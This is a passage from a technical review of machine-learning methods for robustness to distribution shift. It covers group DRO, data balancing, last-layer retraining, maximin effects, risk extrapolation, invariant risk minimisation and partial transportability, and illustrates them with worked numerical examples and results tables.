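Later work found much simpler methods do nearly as well on most of these datasets. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the groups. Reweighting draws examples from every group equally often, like the upweighting above, and subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. They also tested on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity.

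| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Subsampling reduces Waterbirds to only 224 images, yet it had the highest accuracy on that dataset. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Few sentences in MultiNLI contain a negation, so the unstable feature is a mild problem, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing overcorrects for it. Subsampling discards about 96% of the MultiNLI training data, whereas group DRO shifts weight between groups only as much as their losses require.

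ERM also did much better here than in the 2019 experiments, reaching 85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 63.7%. Both teams chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the wider search over settings is a likely reason. This selection method uses group labels, so ERM had already benefited from them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO across the datasets. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

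Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points, compared with 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. Theory explains this for linear classifiers that can separate the classes perfectly. Without regularisation, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Giving those examples different positive weights does not move the boundary, but removing some of them can.

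*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) had found the same contrast in neural networks, where making a network larger reduced worst-group error with subsampling but increased it with reweighting. Standard advice on group DRO still includes regularisation, for example in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

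### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. On birds against a plain grey background, the same network's accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned the features for recognising birds, but its last layer put too much weight on the background.

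Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore keeps the other layers fixed and fits a new last layer to a small held-out dataset in which the groups are the same size. This is logistic regression on the learned features, so it takes little compute, and it matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. It can fail if the network never learned the right features, as happened when Kirichenko and colleagues joined pictures of cars and trucks to simple digits that predicted the label perfectly in training.

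Retraining the last layer on held-out data sometimes helped even when that data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought no improvement over ERM when the held-out groups had exactly the training proportions, but helped a great deal when they were better balanced. They had first suspected that training squeezes the features of each class together, so that held-out examples give a less distorted picture, but their experiments did not support this. Methods that seem to work without group labels often balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong.

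### When group membership is uncertain

Labelling the attribute of every training example is expensive, and some examples, such as a bird photographed on a shore, fit no single group. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) replace the fixed labels with probabilities. They train a classifier to recognise the attribute from a small labelled set, then use its probabilities to divide each example's loss between groups. If the classifier gives a picture of a waterbird a 0.7 probability of showing land, 70% of the loss counts towards waterbirds on land and 30% towards waterbirds on water.

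With attribute labels for the validation set only, worst-group accuracy was 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for group DRO with full labels. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The saving in labels is more impressive, since labelling just 5% of the validation set still gave accuracies of 89.2% and 89.4%.

The groups' distributions are also uncertain, because the analyst has to estimate them from limited and possibly outdated data. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combine the two perturbation classes by placing a Wasserstein ball around each group's estimated distribution and allowing mixtures of the distributions inside the balls. Each round of their algorithm alters the training examples to increase the loss minus a penalty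 for the size of the alteration. It then raises the weights of the groups with high losses and updates the model.

### Maximin effects

Two of the statisticians behind invariant causal prediction had developed their own group-based method before the work on neural networks. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, assume a linear model in each group, Y = Xb_g + noise, with different coefficients b_g but the same distribution of the predictors. They judge coefficients β by their explained variance, which is how much β reduces the squared error compared with always predicting zero (all variables have mean zero):

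V(β, b_g) = E[Y²] − E[(Y − Xβ)²] = 2β′Σb_g − β′Σβ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors. The maximin effects are the coefficients whose smallest explained variance over the groups is as large as possible.

The convex hull of the groups' coefficient vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. **The maximin effects are the point b in this hull with the smallest fitted variance, b′Σb.** This follows because the explained variance V is linear in b_g, so its minimum over the groups is also its minimum over the hull. V is also concave in β, so we can swap the maximum over β and the minimum over the hull. For a fixed b in the hull, V is largest at β = b, where it equals b′Σb, and the maximin effects minimise this value over the hull.

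Suppose there are two independent predictors with variance 1. The first has a coefficient of 1 in every group, and the second has a coefficient η that varies evenly across groups between −4 and 6. Pooled least squares gives (1, 1), whose explained variance is 2η. This ranges from −8, which is much worse than predicting zero, to 12. The maximin effects are (1, 0), with an explained variance of 1 in every group. If the convex hull of the groups' coefficient vectors contains zero, the maximin effects are all zero, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat as a warning that ordinary pooled regression may mislead. Adding a group, even one full of outliers, never increases the fitted variance.

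The groups can also be blocks of time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from 60 recent price changes, with more than half a million training observations. Least squares did very well early in the training period but poorly on the test data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also split the training period into three equal blocks and estimated the maximin effects, which predicted more evenly over time and did better than least squares on the test data.

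### Magging

The geometric form leads to a quick way to compute the estimate, called magging (short for "maximin aggregating"). As Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) describe in *Magging*, the analyst fits a separate regression in each group and averages the fits, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and minimise the variance of the combined predictions. Finding these weights is a small quadratic programme. Any such averaging preserves an effect that all groups share but can cancel effects that differ between groups.

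In a simulation, Bühlmann and Meinshausen generated 50 recordings of a common signal and added seven other frequencies with random phases to each. A plain average of the 50 estimates looked little like the common signal, but magging recovered it quite closely.

*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2016) adds confidence regions, which need large samples. With three predictors and 100 observations per group, the 95% regions contained the true maximin effects in 92% of simulations. With 80 predictors, coverage fell to 57%, and it took 4,000 observations per group to bring it back to 92%.

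### Which loss should the worst group have?

Group DRO minimises the largest raw loss, and a group can have a high loss just because its outcomes are noisy. Suppose X has variance 1 in two hospitals. The slope of Y on X is 1 in the first, with noise variance 1, and 3 in the second, with noise variance 9. The second hospital has the larger loss for every slope up to 4, so group DRO fits that hospital's slope, 3. In the first hospital, a slope of 3 does worse than predicting zero. If the noise variance in the second hospital were also 1, group DRO would fit a slope of 2.

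Explained variance does not depend on the noise, because the noise adds equally to E[Y²] and to the squared error. The maximin slope is 1 in both cases. It never does worse than predicting zero in any group, but it favours groups where the predictors explain little. A third criterion is regret, the loss minus the lowest loss that any allowed predictor can achieve in that group. Regret also removes the noise and gives a slope of 2 in both cases. Freni and colleagues prove that, for all three criteria, the worst mixture is a single group.

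In the two-variable example, the three criteria also disagree:

| What the method optimises | b | Risk in A | Risk in B | Explained variance in A | Explained variance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss (group DRO) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 2.50 |
| Largest regret | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 1.76 | 2.46 |
| Smallest explained variance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.80 | 2.32 |

Group DRO fits B, where the loss is higher, while maximising the smallest explained variance fits A, where there is less variance in Y to explain. Raw loss is the natural choice if large errors are harmful whatever their source, but regret gives a fairer comparison if some groups are just noisier.

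Magging gives b = 0.5 here, so it does not maximise the smallest explained variance. The geometric form requires the predictors to have the same distribution in every group, but their variances differ. Freni and colleagues avoid this requirement by using random forests, which average many decision trees. They grow the trees as usual, then recompute the value predicted in each final branch to minimise the largest risk over the groups.

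In a simulation with three groups whose predictors had different distributions, the mean squared distance from the ideal worst-case predictor was 2.25 for the proposed forest, 4.48 for magging, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network. The neural network had the same objective as the proposed forest, so its poor result reflects the difficulty of training it.

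## How do invariance and group-based robustness differ?

Group DRO's guarantee covers every mixture of its training groups but no other distributions. Invariance methods use the differences between the same groups to protect against shifts beyond those mixtures. This requires an assumption about what can change, and if the assumption is wrong, the methods may predict worse than ordinary least squares.

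In the two-variable example, group DRO weights X1 and X2 by one half each, and the resulting predictor has a risk of 0.25 + 0.25t. This risk never exceeds 0.50 on mixtures of A and B. Using X1 alone gives a risk of 1 at every t, which is twice the risk of group DRO in B and about three times its risk in A. Group DRO keeps the lower risk until t = 3, somewhat beyond the range its guarantee covers, but its risk rises to 25.25 at t = 100.

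### Why reweighting A and B cannot remove the symptom

Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under standard smoothness conditions, that a predictor that minimizes the worst-group risk is also a stationary point of some nonnegative weighted average of the group risks. This remains true if the analyst subtracts a constant from each group's risk. In the example, a weighted average of A and B acts like a single environment whose t lies between 0.25 and 1, so the weight b on the symptom must lie between 0.5 and 0.8. These bounds on b apply to all three criteria compared earlier (loss, regret and explained variance).

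A training hospital with t = 100 would solve the problem, because group DRO would then give the symptom a weight of 0.01 without any causal assumption. The choice of groups therefore matters as much as the choice of method. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) ran group DRO on Colored MNIST with the two training environments as groups. Test accuracy was 22.3%, barely better than the 17.1% of ERM, because colour predicts the label well in both environments and in every mixture of them.

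Sagawa and colleagues would instead form one group for each combination of label and colour. The test environment, where the correlation reverses, is then a mixture of these groups. With unlimited data, the predictor that does best on its worst group would ignore colour, since a classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in all four groups. But to form these groups, the analyst must already suspect colour and record it for every training image. An invariance method requires only a record of which environment each image came from.

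### From mixtures to negative weights

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, define interpolation as mixing the training distributions with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For extrapolation they adopt a proposal by Krueger and colleagues, in which the weights still add up to 1 but may be negative, down to some limit −α. The resulting method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), minimises

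max Σₑ qₑR(f, e) over weights with Σₑ qₑ = 1 and qₑ ≥ −α.

With α = 0 this is group DRO. For larger α, the worst choice puts −α on every environment except the one with the highest risk, which receives the rest. If R_max is that highest risk, the objective becomes

**R_max + α Σₑ (R_max − R(f, e)).**

The second term penalises the gap in risk between the worst environment and each of the others. As α grows, the method increasingly forces the risks to be equal, even if this raises the risk in the easier environments.

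In the two-variable example, every linear predictor has higher risk in environment B than in A, except X1 alone, which has the same risk in both. With α = 1, the objective is 2R_B − R_A. If the coefficient on X1 is 1 − b, this equals (1 − b)² + 1.75b², which is smallest at b = 0.364. For general α, the minimum is at b = 1/(2 + 0.75α).

| Lowest weight | b | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk at t = 100 | Lower risk than X1 alone until |
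|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 0.500 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 25.25 | t = 3 |
| −1 | 0.364 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 13.63 | t = 4.5 |
| −10 | 0.105 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.91 | t = 18 |
| −100 | 0.013 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | t = 153 |
| → −∞ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

DRIG gives the same predictors when A is its reference environment and γ = 2 + 2α. Both methods magnify the difference between A and B.

For linear predictors, the risk is linear in v and t, so 2R_B − R_A is the risk in an environment with v = 3 and t = 1.75, which could well exist. The same combination of the distributions, twice B minus A, is not a distribution. If the variables are Gaussian, its density is negative near zero. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can produce negative probabilities, so the perturbation class of MM-REx may contain cases that no test environment could match.

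They found a variance penalty simpler and more stable to train. V-REx minimises

Σₑ R(f, e) + λ Var(R(f, 1), …, R(f, m)),

where the variance is taken over the m training risks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ERM with equal weights on the environments, and as λ → ∞ it also forces the risks to be equal. In the example it approaches X1 slowly: b is 0.32 at λ = 100 and still 0.085 at λ = 10,000. The gap between the two risks is 0.75b², so its square shrinks with the fourth power of b and the penalty has little force once b is small.

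On Colored MNIST, V-REx had a test accuracy of 68.7% and MM-REx 66.1%, both close to IRM's 66.9%. All three used settings tuned on the test environment.

### When equal risks identify the causes

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) clarifies whether equal risks have anything to do with causes in linear models. Its method, NegDRO, is the linear squared-error version of MM-REx. The paper assumes that environments only add shifts or noise to the predictors' equations, that these additions are uncorrelated with the noise already there, and that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment. It allows hidden confounders.

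Let d be the difference between a predictor's coefficients and the causal ones. The risk in each environment then has three parts:

- the noise variance of Y, which is the same everywhere
- a term proportional to d, due to confounding and to effects of Y, which is also the same everywhere
- a term quadratic in d, which grows with the strength of the shifts in that environment.

Suppose the shifts in one collection of environments are on average stronger, in every direction, than those in another. A predictor with the same risk in every environment must have the same average risk in both collections. But subtracting the second average from the first cancels the parts that do not vary and leaves a positive difference unless d is zero, so only the causal coefficients have equal risks.

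Two environments can satisfy this condition with any number of predictors. B satisfies it relative to A because it adds variance 1 to X1 and 0.75 to the noise in X2. The condition fails when three environments each disturb a different one of three predictors equally strongly, and other prediction rules then have equal risks too. It also fails if A and B swap their values of t. MM-REx then keeps a weight of 0.36 on the symptom for large α, as DRIG did.

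Negative weights can make the objective non-convex, so an algorithm might get stuck at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their condition, every stationary point is close to the causal coefficients if α is large, so ordinary gradient steps suffice. In their experiments with 25 predictors, the subset searches of invariant causal prediction and EILLS took more than half an hour.

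Krueger and colleagues use a different design, in which the environments force each input variable to three different values in turn. If a model has the wrong coefficients, setting its risk under intervention equal to its risk without intervention gives a quadratic equation in the forced value. This equation has at most two solutions, so the two risks must differ for at least one of the three values, which reveals the error.

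Equal risks can also help when no relation changes. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in here, a model cannot tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so it raises an alarm at the same rate for both. Missing a high-risk patient incurs a loss of 3, and a false alarm incurs a loss of 1. If 40% of patients in one training hospital and 50% in the other are high-risk, ERM and group DRO both always raise the alarm, with an average loss of 0.6 in the first hospital and 0.5 in the second. In a hospital with no high-risk patients, the average loss would be 1. Raising the alarm 75% of the time gives an average loss of 0.75 in every hospital, and this is the only rule with equal risks. IRM's objective does not favor this rule, because the relation between patients and outcomes is already stable.

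Krueger and colleagues tested this advantage on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between environments. V-REx was more accurate than IRM on each version. In a random search over 340 settings, with the mix strongly unbalanced, IRM never beat guessing. V-REx beat it in 2% to 24% of the trials, so its success still depended heavily on the settings.

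### When the outcome is noisier in some environments

The argument from equal risks assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment. Suppose instead that two new training environments both have v = 1 and t = 1, but the noise in Y has variance 1 in the quiet environment and 4 in the noisy one. The risk of the predictor (1 − b)X1 + bX2 is now (1 − b)²s + b²t, where s is the variance of the noise in Y.

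| Method | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk, quiet | Risk, noisy | Risk, quiet but t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 51.1 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 64.0 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 46.9 |
| Equal risks | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.0 |
| IRM (λ → ∞) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.0 |

Group DRO fits the noisy environment, because every predictor except the one that uses X2 alone has a higher risk there. Requiring equal risks is an even worse way to identify the causes. X1 alone has risks of 1 and 4, so it fails this requirement. The risks are equal only when b is 1, which removes the noise in Y from the error, and the best predictor with b equal to 1 uses the effect of Y and ignores its cause. Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for the general version of this chain.

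Whether that is a mistake depends on the perturbation class. If only the noise in Y can change, the symptom alone is the safest predictor, because its risk stays at 1 while the risk of X1 grows with s. The symptom becomes a bad choice once its own noise can change.

IRM does not require equal risks. The average of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, so X1 alone satisfies IRM's condition. For IRMv1, subtracting the quiet environment's penalty condition from the noisy one's gives 3b(1 − b) = 0, so b is 0 or 1. If b = 1, no weight on X1 satisfies either condition, so b must be 0. The only remaining solutions are X1 and the zero predictor, and X1 has the lower risk. Invariant causal prediction would reject X1 and every other set of predictors because the noise variance differs between environments.

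Krueger and colleagues saw the same pattern in the simulated data that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM. In the version of the data with unmixed inputs and no hidden confounders, V-REx and IRM both recovered the weights almost exactly when the noise in the effects of Y varied. When the noise in Y varied instead, the mean squared error of the weights on the effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM.

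### Can regret correct for the noise?

A natural reply is to subtract from each environment's risk a baseline that reflects how hard prediction is in that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, with suitable baselines, IRM's worst-case theory would no longer require a limit on how noisy Y can become.

Regret is a predictor's risk minus the lowest achievable risk in the same environment, which is 0.5 in the quiet environment and 0.8 in the noisy one. Minimising the largest regret gives b = 0.68, which lies between the best values for the two environments (0.5 and 0.8), so the predictor still relies on the symptom. Requiring equal regrets gives the same predictor and rules out X1 alone, which has regrets of 0.5 and 3.2. The lowest achievable risk is a poor baseline for finding causes because the predictor that achieves it uses the symptom.

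The right baseline would be the noise variance of Y given its direct causes, which is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Subtracting it from the risks of X1 leaves zero in both environments. But an analyst who knew these variances would already know a good deal about the causal equation.

Krueger and colleagues tried the total variance of Y as a baseline, but it did not work. In the simulation just described, it reduced the error in the weights on the effects from 19.2 to 1.04 but raised the error in the weights on the causes from 0.04 to 0.77. It also spoiled the results where the noise in Y was constant. A likely reason can be seen in the original A and B, where the variance of Y differs (2 in A and 3 in B) only because of X1. Subtracting these baselines makes the risks of predicting from X1 alone look unequal, and the best predictor that passes the new test gives the symptom a weight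 of 1.15. Its risk at t = 100 is 133, more than three times that of pooled ERM.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use regret in another sense, for an analyst who keeps learning. In each round, the analyst chooses a predictor, an opponent chooses an environment, and the analyst sees the loss. The regret is the total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. They argue that a one-off worst case is too pessimistic for many uses, because new environments, such as hospitals, are not chosen to maximize the predictor's loss.

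If the opponent may only choose mixtures and the loss is strongly convex, the total regret after T rounds must grow at least in proportion to log T in the worst case. Refitting ERM to all environments seen so far achieves this rate. If the opponent may also use negative weights but must fix the sequence in advance, the lower bound rises to √T. ERM with random noise added to its objective can match this bound, but only if the analyst can solve difficult non-convex problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that guaranteeing an average regret that tends to zero is NP-hard in this case. The result of Wang and colleagues is consistent with this because it covers only objectives that arise from additive shifts in a linear causal model.

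Later data can greatly reduce the risk in the two-variable example. If the analyst collects outcomes from the environment with t = 100 and refits ERM with equal weight on all three environments, b falls from 0.615 to 0.029 and the risk in that environment falls from 38.02 to 1.03. The patients in the first sample still receive the bad predictions, so refitting is no substitute for robustness when a single error can be very harmful.

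### Choosing and combining

The table compares the three approaches. Its figures are for the original two-variable example at t = 1, where the lowest possible risk is 0.50.

| | Group DRO | Risk extrapolation | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group or environment | Any subgroup, often a combination of label and attribute | A setting such as a hospital or period | A setting such as a hospital or period |
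| Labels needed for training | Outcome and group | Outcome and environment | Outcome and environment |
| Perturbation class | Mixtures of the groups | Weighted combinations with weights down to −α | Environments in which the learned relation still holds |
| Assumption about Y | None beyond the mixtures | Same noise variance everywhere, if the aim is to find causes | Same average of Y given the stable features |
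| Cost under mild shift | Risk 0.50 | Risk 0.54 with α = 1, up to 1.00 | Risk up to 1.00 |
| Typical failure | A shift beyond the groups, or one noisy group that dominates | Unequal noise in Y | Too few environments, or a penalty too weak to detect unstable features |

Group DRO suits problems where the analyst can list the groups and expects mainly their proportions to change, as when a network of clinics will treat the same kinds of patients in different numbers. Invariance suits predictions for places not on the list, provided the training environments already show which relations are unstable. If some clinics record the outcome less reliably than others, IRM's condition is a better target than equal risks, as long as the recording errors do not shift the average outcome.

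The worst training group may also have little relevance to later groups. Qiao and Peng (2023), in *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore arrange the groups in a graph, for example by linking neighbouring American states. Their method gives a higher prior weight to groups that lie on many shortest paths between other groups, and penalises weights far from this prior. This adds knowledge about which groups matter, but the weights remain nonnegative, so in the two-variable example b would still lie between 0.5 and 0.8.

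Analysts can combine methods when they expect more than one kind of shift. DRIG covers stronger disturbances in the directions seen in training. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* adds a penalty to DRIG that covers changes in how often high or low predictions occur when the relation between all the predictors and Y stays the same.

MM-REx with a moderate α is a compromise between group DRO and invariance, and the analyst can check how much each increase in α worsens performance in the training environments.

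## What if the data do not single out one invariant predictor?

Often there are only two or three training environments, or they are very similar, or someone has pooled the records and deleted the labels showing which environment each came from. Several predictors may then look equally stable in training but behave very differently in a new environment.

Suppose that in the two-variable example only the variance of smoke exposure differs between A and B, while the noise variance of X2 stays at 0.25. Two different causal models then fit the data:

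- Symptom model: Y ← X1 + N and X2 ← Y + M
- Cause model: X2 ← X1 + N + M and Y ← X2 − M

In the symptom model, X2 is an effect of Y, as before. In the cause model, X2 is a direct cause of Y, and M is a hidden confounder. Both models make Y equal to X1 + N and X2 equal to X1 + N + M, so their data are identical in every environment that changes only smoke exposure. They differ once something disturbs X2 directly, because the disturbance reaches Y only in the cause model. If the disturbance has variance s, the predictor (1 − b)X1 + bX2 has these risks:

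- Symptom model: (1 − b)² + 0.25b² + b²s
- Cause model: (1 − b)² + 0.25b² + (1 − b)²s

The table uses s = 99.75, which raises the symptom's noise variance to 100.

| Predictor | b | Risk in A and B | New risk, symptom model | New risk, cause model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.75 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.31 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| Least squares | 0.8 | 0.20 | 64.04 | 4.19 |
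| X2 alone | 1 | 0.25 | 100.00 | 0.25 |

No amount of extra data from A and B would tell us which of the last two columns applies.

### Bounding the risk over all models that fit

One response is to choose the predictor with the best guarantee across all the models that the data allow. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* works this out for linear models in which an environment adds a shift S to the predictors:

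- X = S + η
- Y = Xβ + ξ

The noise terms η and ξ have the same distribution everywhere but may be correlated, for example because of a hidden confounder. The analyst supplies a matrix C that limits the test shifts, so that E[SS′] ≼ C. For coefficients b, the largest risk under these shifts is

(β − b)′(Σ + C)(β − b) + 2(β − b)′κ + σ²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of η, κ holds the covariances of η with ξ, and σ² is the variance of ξ. The best choice is b = β + (Σ + C)⁻¹κ. It equals least squares in an unshifted environment if C is zero, and it approaches the causal coefficients β as C grows in every direction.

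The analyst must know β, Σ, κ and σ² to use this formula, but the training data may not determine them. We call parameters observationally equivalent if they produce the same training distributions. The two models above are equivalent, with β = (1, 0) in one and β = (0, 1) in the other. The paper therefore takes a second maximum, over all equivalent parameters, and calls the result the worst-case robust risk. Its minimum is the best guarantee possible given the training data and the limit on the shifts.

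If the symptom model and the cause model are the only candidates, that minimum is 25.25, with equal weights on X1 and X2. The corresponding figure is 64.04 for least squares and 100.75 for X1 alone. Predicting from X1 alone is safe only if we know that X1 is the cause.

The guarantee also needs a limit on the coefficients. Any β of the form (1 − c, c) fits the data from A and B, and the risk under the disturbance contains the term (b − c)²s. If c could be any number, every predictor's worst-case robust risk would be infinite.

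The paper proves that existing robust methods fall short of the best achievable guarantee when the data do not single out one invariant predictor. In its test on gene activity, these methods fell further behind as the share of test data from unseen environments grew.

### Using a known causal graph

A doctor who knows that X2 is a symptom can rule out the cause model. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, show how to use such knowledge without assuming linear equations. The analyst draws a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks each variable whose equation or noise may differ between a training environment and the target. If the data and the diagram determine a predictor's risk in the target, that risk is transportable. If they only narrow it to a range, the task is to find the smallest valid upper bound, which is called partial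 transportability.

For discrete variables, the bound comes from an optimisation over all possible systems. If a cause X and an outcome Y are both binary, there are only four functions from X to Y: always 0, always 1, copy X and reverse X. However complicated the hidden variables are, they only determine the value of X and which of these functions gives Y, so eight probabilities describe any such system. The optimisation maximises the error in the target over these probabilities, while requiring that the system reproduce the training distributions and that any variable without a mark have the same mechanism in the target as in training.

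The number of possible functions grows very quickly with the number of causes (ten binary causes allow 2¹⁰²⁴), so Jalaldoust and colleagues developed a version with neural networks, Neural-TR. It uses one network per equation and shares a network between environments wherever the equation is the same according to the diagram. A second algorithm, causal robust optimisation (CRO), repeatedly finds the worst target for the current classifier, generates data from that target, and retrains the classifier to minimise its largest error over all the generated datasets. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error.

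One of their simulations has ten binary causes. The outcome Y is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden variable reverses Y in 20% of cases. In training, a feature W indicates almost perfectly whether Y was reversed. Another feature, Z, copies Y in 90% of cases and W in the rest. Only the mechanisms for the causes and W may change across distributions.

A classifier that used the causes and W had errors of 1% and 4% in the two training environments, but Neural-TR found a target where its error was about 90%. Using the causes alone gives an error of 20% everywhere. CRO learned to use only Z, an effect of Y, with an estimated worst-case error of 5%. That estimate is too low, because the equations allow a target in which W always differs from Y, and there Z is wrong in 10% of cases. Z is still the better choice, but a gradient search can miss the worst target, so the reported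 worst-case error may not be a true upper bound.

On Colored MNIST, the diagram specified that only the mechanism for colour could change. Neural-TR estimated these worst-case errors:

| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| IRM | 0.65 |
| Trained on images without colour | 0.25 |
| CRO | 0.25 |

CRO needed three rounds. The first generated dataset linked colour to the label almost perfectly, so the classifier learned to use colour. The next dataset reversed the link, so a classifier could do well on both only by using the digit. IRM's error is about twice what Arjovsky and colleagues found in their test, so this IRM model probably relied more on colour than theirs did. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because only CRO received the diagram. Most of the difficulty in this task is working out that only colour can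 change.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

If the environment labels are missing, an analyst can try to construct them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model with ERM and keep it fixed.
2. Divide the training cases into two environments so that the fixed model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
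3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

In the second step, each case has a probability of belonging to each environment, and gradient steps adjust these probabilities. The IRMv1 penalty measures how much the loss in each environment changes when the predictions are scaled. Scaling them up lowers the loss on cases the classifier gets right and raises it on cases it gets wrong, so the penalty is large when one environment contains the classifier's correct predictions and the other contains its mistakes.

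In Colored MNIST, colour and digit disagree with the label independently of each other, so the outcome of the split depends entirely on which feature the ERM model uses:

| Feature used by the ERM model | Accuracy of colour, correct cases | Accuracy of colour, mistakes | Accuracy of the digit, correct cases | Accuracy of the digit, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
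| Digit | 85% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

If the ERM model uses colour, the relationship between colour and label differs across the split, while the relationship between digit and label stays stable. This contrast is much sharper than in the original environments, and Creager and colleagues found that IRM had higher test accuracy with the inferred environments than with the original ones.

If the ERM model uses the digit, however, the split makes the digit look unstable and colour look stable, so the third step would favour colour. This could happen if colour agreed with the label in only 70% of cases, because ERM would then rely more on the digit. The pooled data cannot show which feature is unstable, so the method must also assume that ordinary training relies mainly on unstable features. It also lets the outcome influence how the analyst divides the data, which violates an assumption that invariant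 causal prediction depends on.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the first model uses only the unstable feature, splitting the data by whether the label agrees with that feature gives the largest possible violation of invariance. This guarantee doesn't hold if the model uses a mixture of features, but the method can still work. On Waterbirds, it put most of the birds on their usual backgrounds into one environment and most of the others into the second. This improved worst-group accuracy by 18% compared with ordinary training, without group labels for the training images.

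### Creating environments from a single distribution

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* also works with a single unlabelled dataset, but it relies on an assumption about the equation for the outcome:

Y ← g(X) + ε,

where ε has mean zero and is independent of g(X). The causal function g may ignore some of the variables in X, and these may include effects of Y. Because ε is independent of g(X), the causal predictor has the same mean squared error whether it predicts a high value or a low one. In the two-variable example, X1 has a mean squared error of 1 among patients with little exposure to smoke and also among those with a lot.

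Other predictors often lack this property, and reweighting the data can expose them. Giving more weight to cases with high predictions, for instance, creates a synthetic environment in which high predictions are more common. A predictor has the same risk in all environments of this kind only if its mean squared error does not depend on the value it predicts. To check this, it is enough to compare the cases whose predictions fall below a threshold with the whole dataset, for every threshold. With F for the prediction and R for its squared error, the penalty is the average over thresholds s of

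(E[R·1{F ≤ s}] − E[R]·P(F ≤ s))²,

where the thresholds have the same distribution as the predictions. The method minimises the risk plus λ times this penalty.

The causal function has zero penalty, but other functions may too. The paper therefore adds an orthogonality condition, which requires every predictor f with zero penalty to be uncorrelated with ε. For such a predictor,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(g(X) − f(X))²] + E[ε²].

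This is smallest when f equals g, so the causal function has the lowest risk among the predictors with zero penalty. A large λ leads to this function.

The condition fails for jointly Gaussian data whenever least squares differs from the causal function. In environment A, the least-squares predictor is 0.2X1 + 0.8X2. Its error is uncorrelated with X1 and X2, and therefore independent of them because the variables are jointly Gaussian. Its mean squared error is then 0.20 at every predicted value. The penalty is zero and the risk is lower than the 1.00 of X1 alone, so the method returns the least-squares predictor for every λ. Orthogonality fails because this predictor has a covariance of 0.8 with the noise N. Nobody observes N in real data, so one distribution is not enough to test the condition.

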